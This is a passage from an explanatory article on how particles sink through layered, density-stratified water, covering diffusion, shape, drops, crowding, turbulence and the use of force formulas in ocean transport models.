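In uniform water, the 6 mm particle would sink at about 5 mm/s. Hunt and colleagues tested five agar spheres in salt water and confirmed the unusual order of speeds, with the smallest sinking fastest. Their formula slightly overestimated the measured speeds, while a full simulation matched them closely.

An equation that treats $\rho_s$ as fixed can't describe any of this. It would need to track the salt in the pores, which, like the volume of attached liquid, depends on the particle's past.

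### Irregular shapes and drops

Diffusion also changes the effect of shape. For an ellipsoid, Hunt and colleagues replace $r^2$ with

$$r_e^2=\frac{3}{1/b_1^2+1/b_2^2+1/b_3^2}$$

where $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are half the lengths of its three axes. A disk-like particle with half-axes of 2, 2 and 0.5 mm sinks 2.4 times as fast as a sphere of the same volume, because salt has a shorter way to its center.

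Because of their shape, solid flakes and fibers can tilt, drift sideways and shed light liquid unevenly. A formula for the vertical motion of a sphere includes none of these effects. Sediment researchers often account for shape with a fitted coefficient, but Metelkin and Vowinckel caution that there is no agreed way to choose a sphere to represent an irregular floc.

They also found that two quite different models fitted measured floc speeds about equally well. One assumed that a floc becomes less dense as it grows and that water can't flow through it, while the other assumed constant porosity and let water through. In their simulations, letting water flow through the flocs made a significant difference in layered water and in crowded suspensions. Tests in uniform water therefore can't show which model will work at an interface.

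Oil drops are another common pollutant, and they can also reverse direction at an interface. But Mortenfeld and colleagues attribute the rebound of drops to surface tension, including differences in tension that pull liquid along the drop's surface. Solid spheres don't rebound this way, so there is no reason to expect an equation fitted to them to work for drops.

### Many particles at once

In a settling tank, particles sink through one another's wakes. The glass-sphere experiment by Kang and colleagues gives some idea of how this affects their sinking. They released the 4 mm spheres four, six or eight times a second through an ethanol layer 10 to 40 sphere diameters deep, above a much more viscous oil, and tracked them with two cameras at right angles.

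The spheres drifted sideways in the ethanol and then sank almost straight down in the oil. Seen from above, many turned nearly 90 degrees about eight or nine diameters below the boundary. Spheres released closer together spread out less.

At their terminal velocity in the oil, about 170 mm/s, the spheres would be roughly 11 diameters apart at the lowest release rate and 5 at the highest. Kang and colleagues measured drag 50 diameters below the boundary. In most cases it was still higher than for a single sphere in oil, which they attribute to ethanol that the spheres had carried down. Drag fell as the release rate rose, probably because each sphere sank in the wake of the one before it.

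A neighboring sphere can reduce the drag on a sphere while light liquid increases it, so the force on a single sphere would not be enough to predict the motion of a group. The numbers from the glass spheres do not apply to the 10 mm spheres, because the glass spheres were more than twice as dense as either liquid.

Wastewater tanks are even more crowded. *A comprehensive, data-driven, universal force modeling approach for dense particle-laden flows* describes a machine-learning model of the forces on individual particles in crowded flows. Its training data came from 48 simulations in which particles took up between 1.7 and 26 percent of the volume. An equation for layered tanks would need similar data with a density interface added. The 321 spheres can't provide it because they were released five minutes apart.

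### Turbulence

Natural water is rarely as still as the liquid in the laboratory tank. *Bounds to the Basset-Boussinesq force on particle laden stratified flows* (Reartes and Mininni, 2024) reports that the smallest eddies in parts of the upper ocean turn over in about 3 seconds. These eddies are about 2 mm wide and move at about 0.6 mm/s, and larger eddies move faster. Marine particles sink at 0.05 to 4.8 mm/s, so turbulence could carry many of them up or down without any stratification force. A bounce of 30 to 150 seconds would last through 10 to 50 turnovers, which could strip away the light liquid or mix it with its surroundings.

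Reartes and Mininni also show that the history force is small enough to ignore when $N\tau_p$ is well below 1, where $\tau_p=r^2/(3\nu)$ is a particle's response time. $N\tau_p$ is 0.0003 for a 2 mm particle in typical ocean layering and 13 for the example sphere, although the second value is only a rough guide because the theory assumes slow, viscous flow. If the researchers left the history force out of their calculation, the new equation could include part of it. Applied to marine particles, the equation would then add a force that barely acts on them.

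### Putting a formula into a transport model

Lazebnik told Ynetnews that the equation can be built into existing models. This is simple in principle for models that follow individual particles, because the formula adds one more force to each particle's equation of motion.

A formula can require far less computation than simulating the flow. In one set-up, Ahmerkamp's team needed about 200,000 grid points to simulate a single sphere, even after using symmetry to reduce the problem to two dimensions. A formula takes perhaps a few dozen arithmetic operations per grain at each time step. The difference matters because a liter of river water containing 0.1 grams of coarse silt holds nearly 300,000 grains.

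Most large models follow a concentration $c$ instead of individual particles:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial (Uc)}{\partial y}+\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(K\frac{\partial c}{\partial y}\right)$$

The first term on the right describes sinking, and the second describes mixing by turbulence of strength $K$. This equation needs a sinking speed, but the force formula gives a force. Someone would first have to use the formula to calculate many particle paths, then summarize them as an average speed or retention time.

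Ahmerkamp and colleagues mention an Earth system model whose thinnest layers are 10 m deep. At 7 mm/s, a sphere near the bouncing threshold takes 24 minutes to sink through such a layer. Pausing for 150 seconds at an interface would lower its average speed by about 10 percent. The model could include this delay, but it would not capture the crowding at the interface. If particles arrive steadily and slow to a tenth of their speed, their concentration there rises tenfold, which affects animals that feed on them and flocs that grow by colliding.

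Formulas for gradual layering are easier to use because they give a steady speed directly. For example, a porous particle 2 mm across with an excess density of 0.5 kg/m³ sinks at 0.90 mm/s in uniform water. At a buoyancy frequency of 0.05 per second, layering increases its drag by 4 percent, according to the formulas by Ahmerkamp's team, and the light water in its pores reduces its net weight by 4 percent. Together, these effects slow the particle to 0.84 mm/s. A model can repeat this calculation at every depth.

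Symbolic regression has already produced formulas for the other term, $K$. In 2025 Aakash Sane and co-workers trained neural networks to predict mixing near the ocean surface under physical constraints, then used symbolic regression to turn the predictions into short equations. According to M2LInES's *Machine Learned Equations for Vertical Mixing in the Ocean Surface Boundary Layer*, the equations are as accurate as the networks. They show how wind stress, heating and cooling, the Earth's rotation and the depth of the mixed layer affect $K$, and revealed a flaw in the standard scheme.

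Eos' *Machine learning rediscovers equations governing ocean biogeochemistry* reports that six equations for tiny suspended iron particles, produced by symbolic regression, performed about as well as the equations in the original ocean model.

Sane's formulas were easier to add to ocean models than the sphere equation would be, because those models already use $K$. A good intermediate test of the sphere equation would be to drop millimeter-sized plastic beads through an interface tens of centimeters thick, first in still water and then in gently stirred water.
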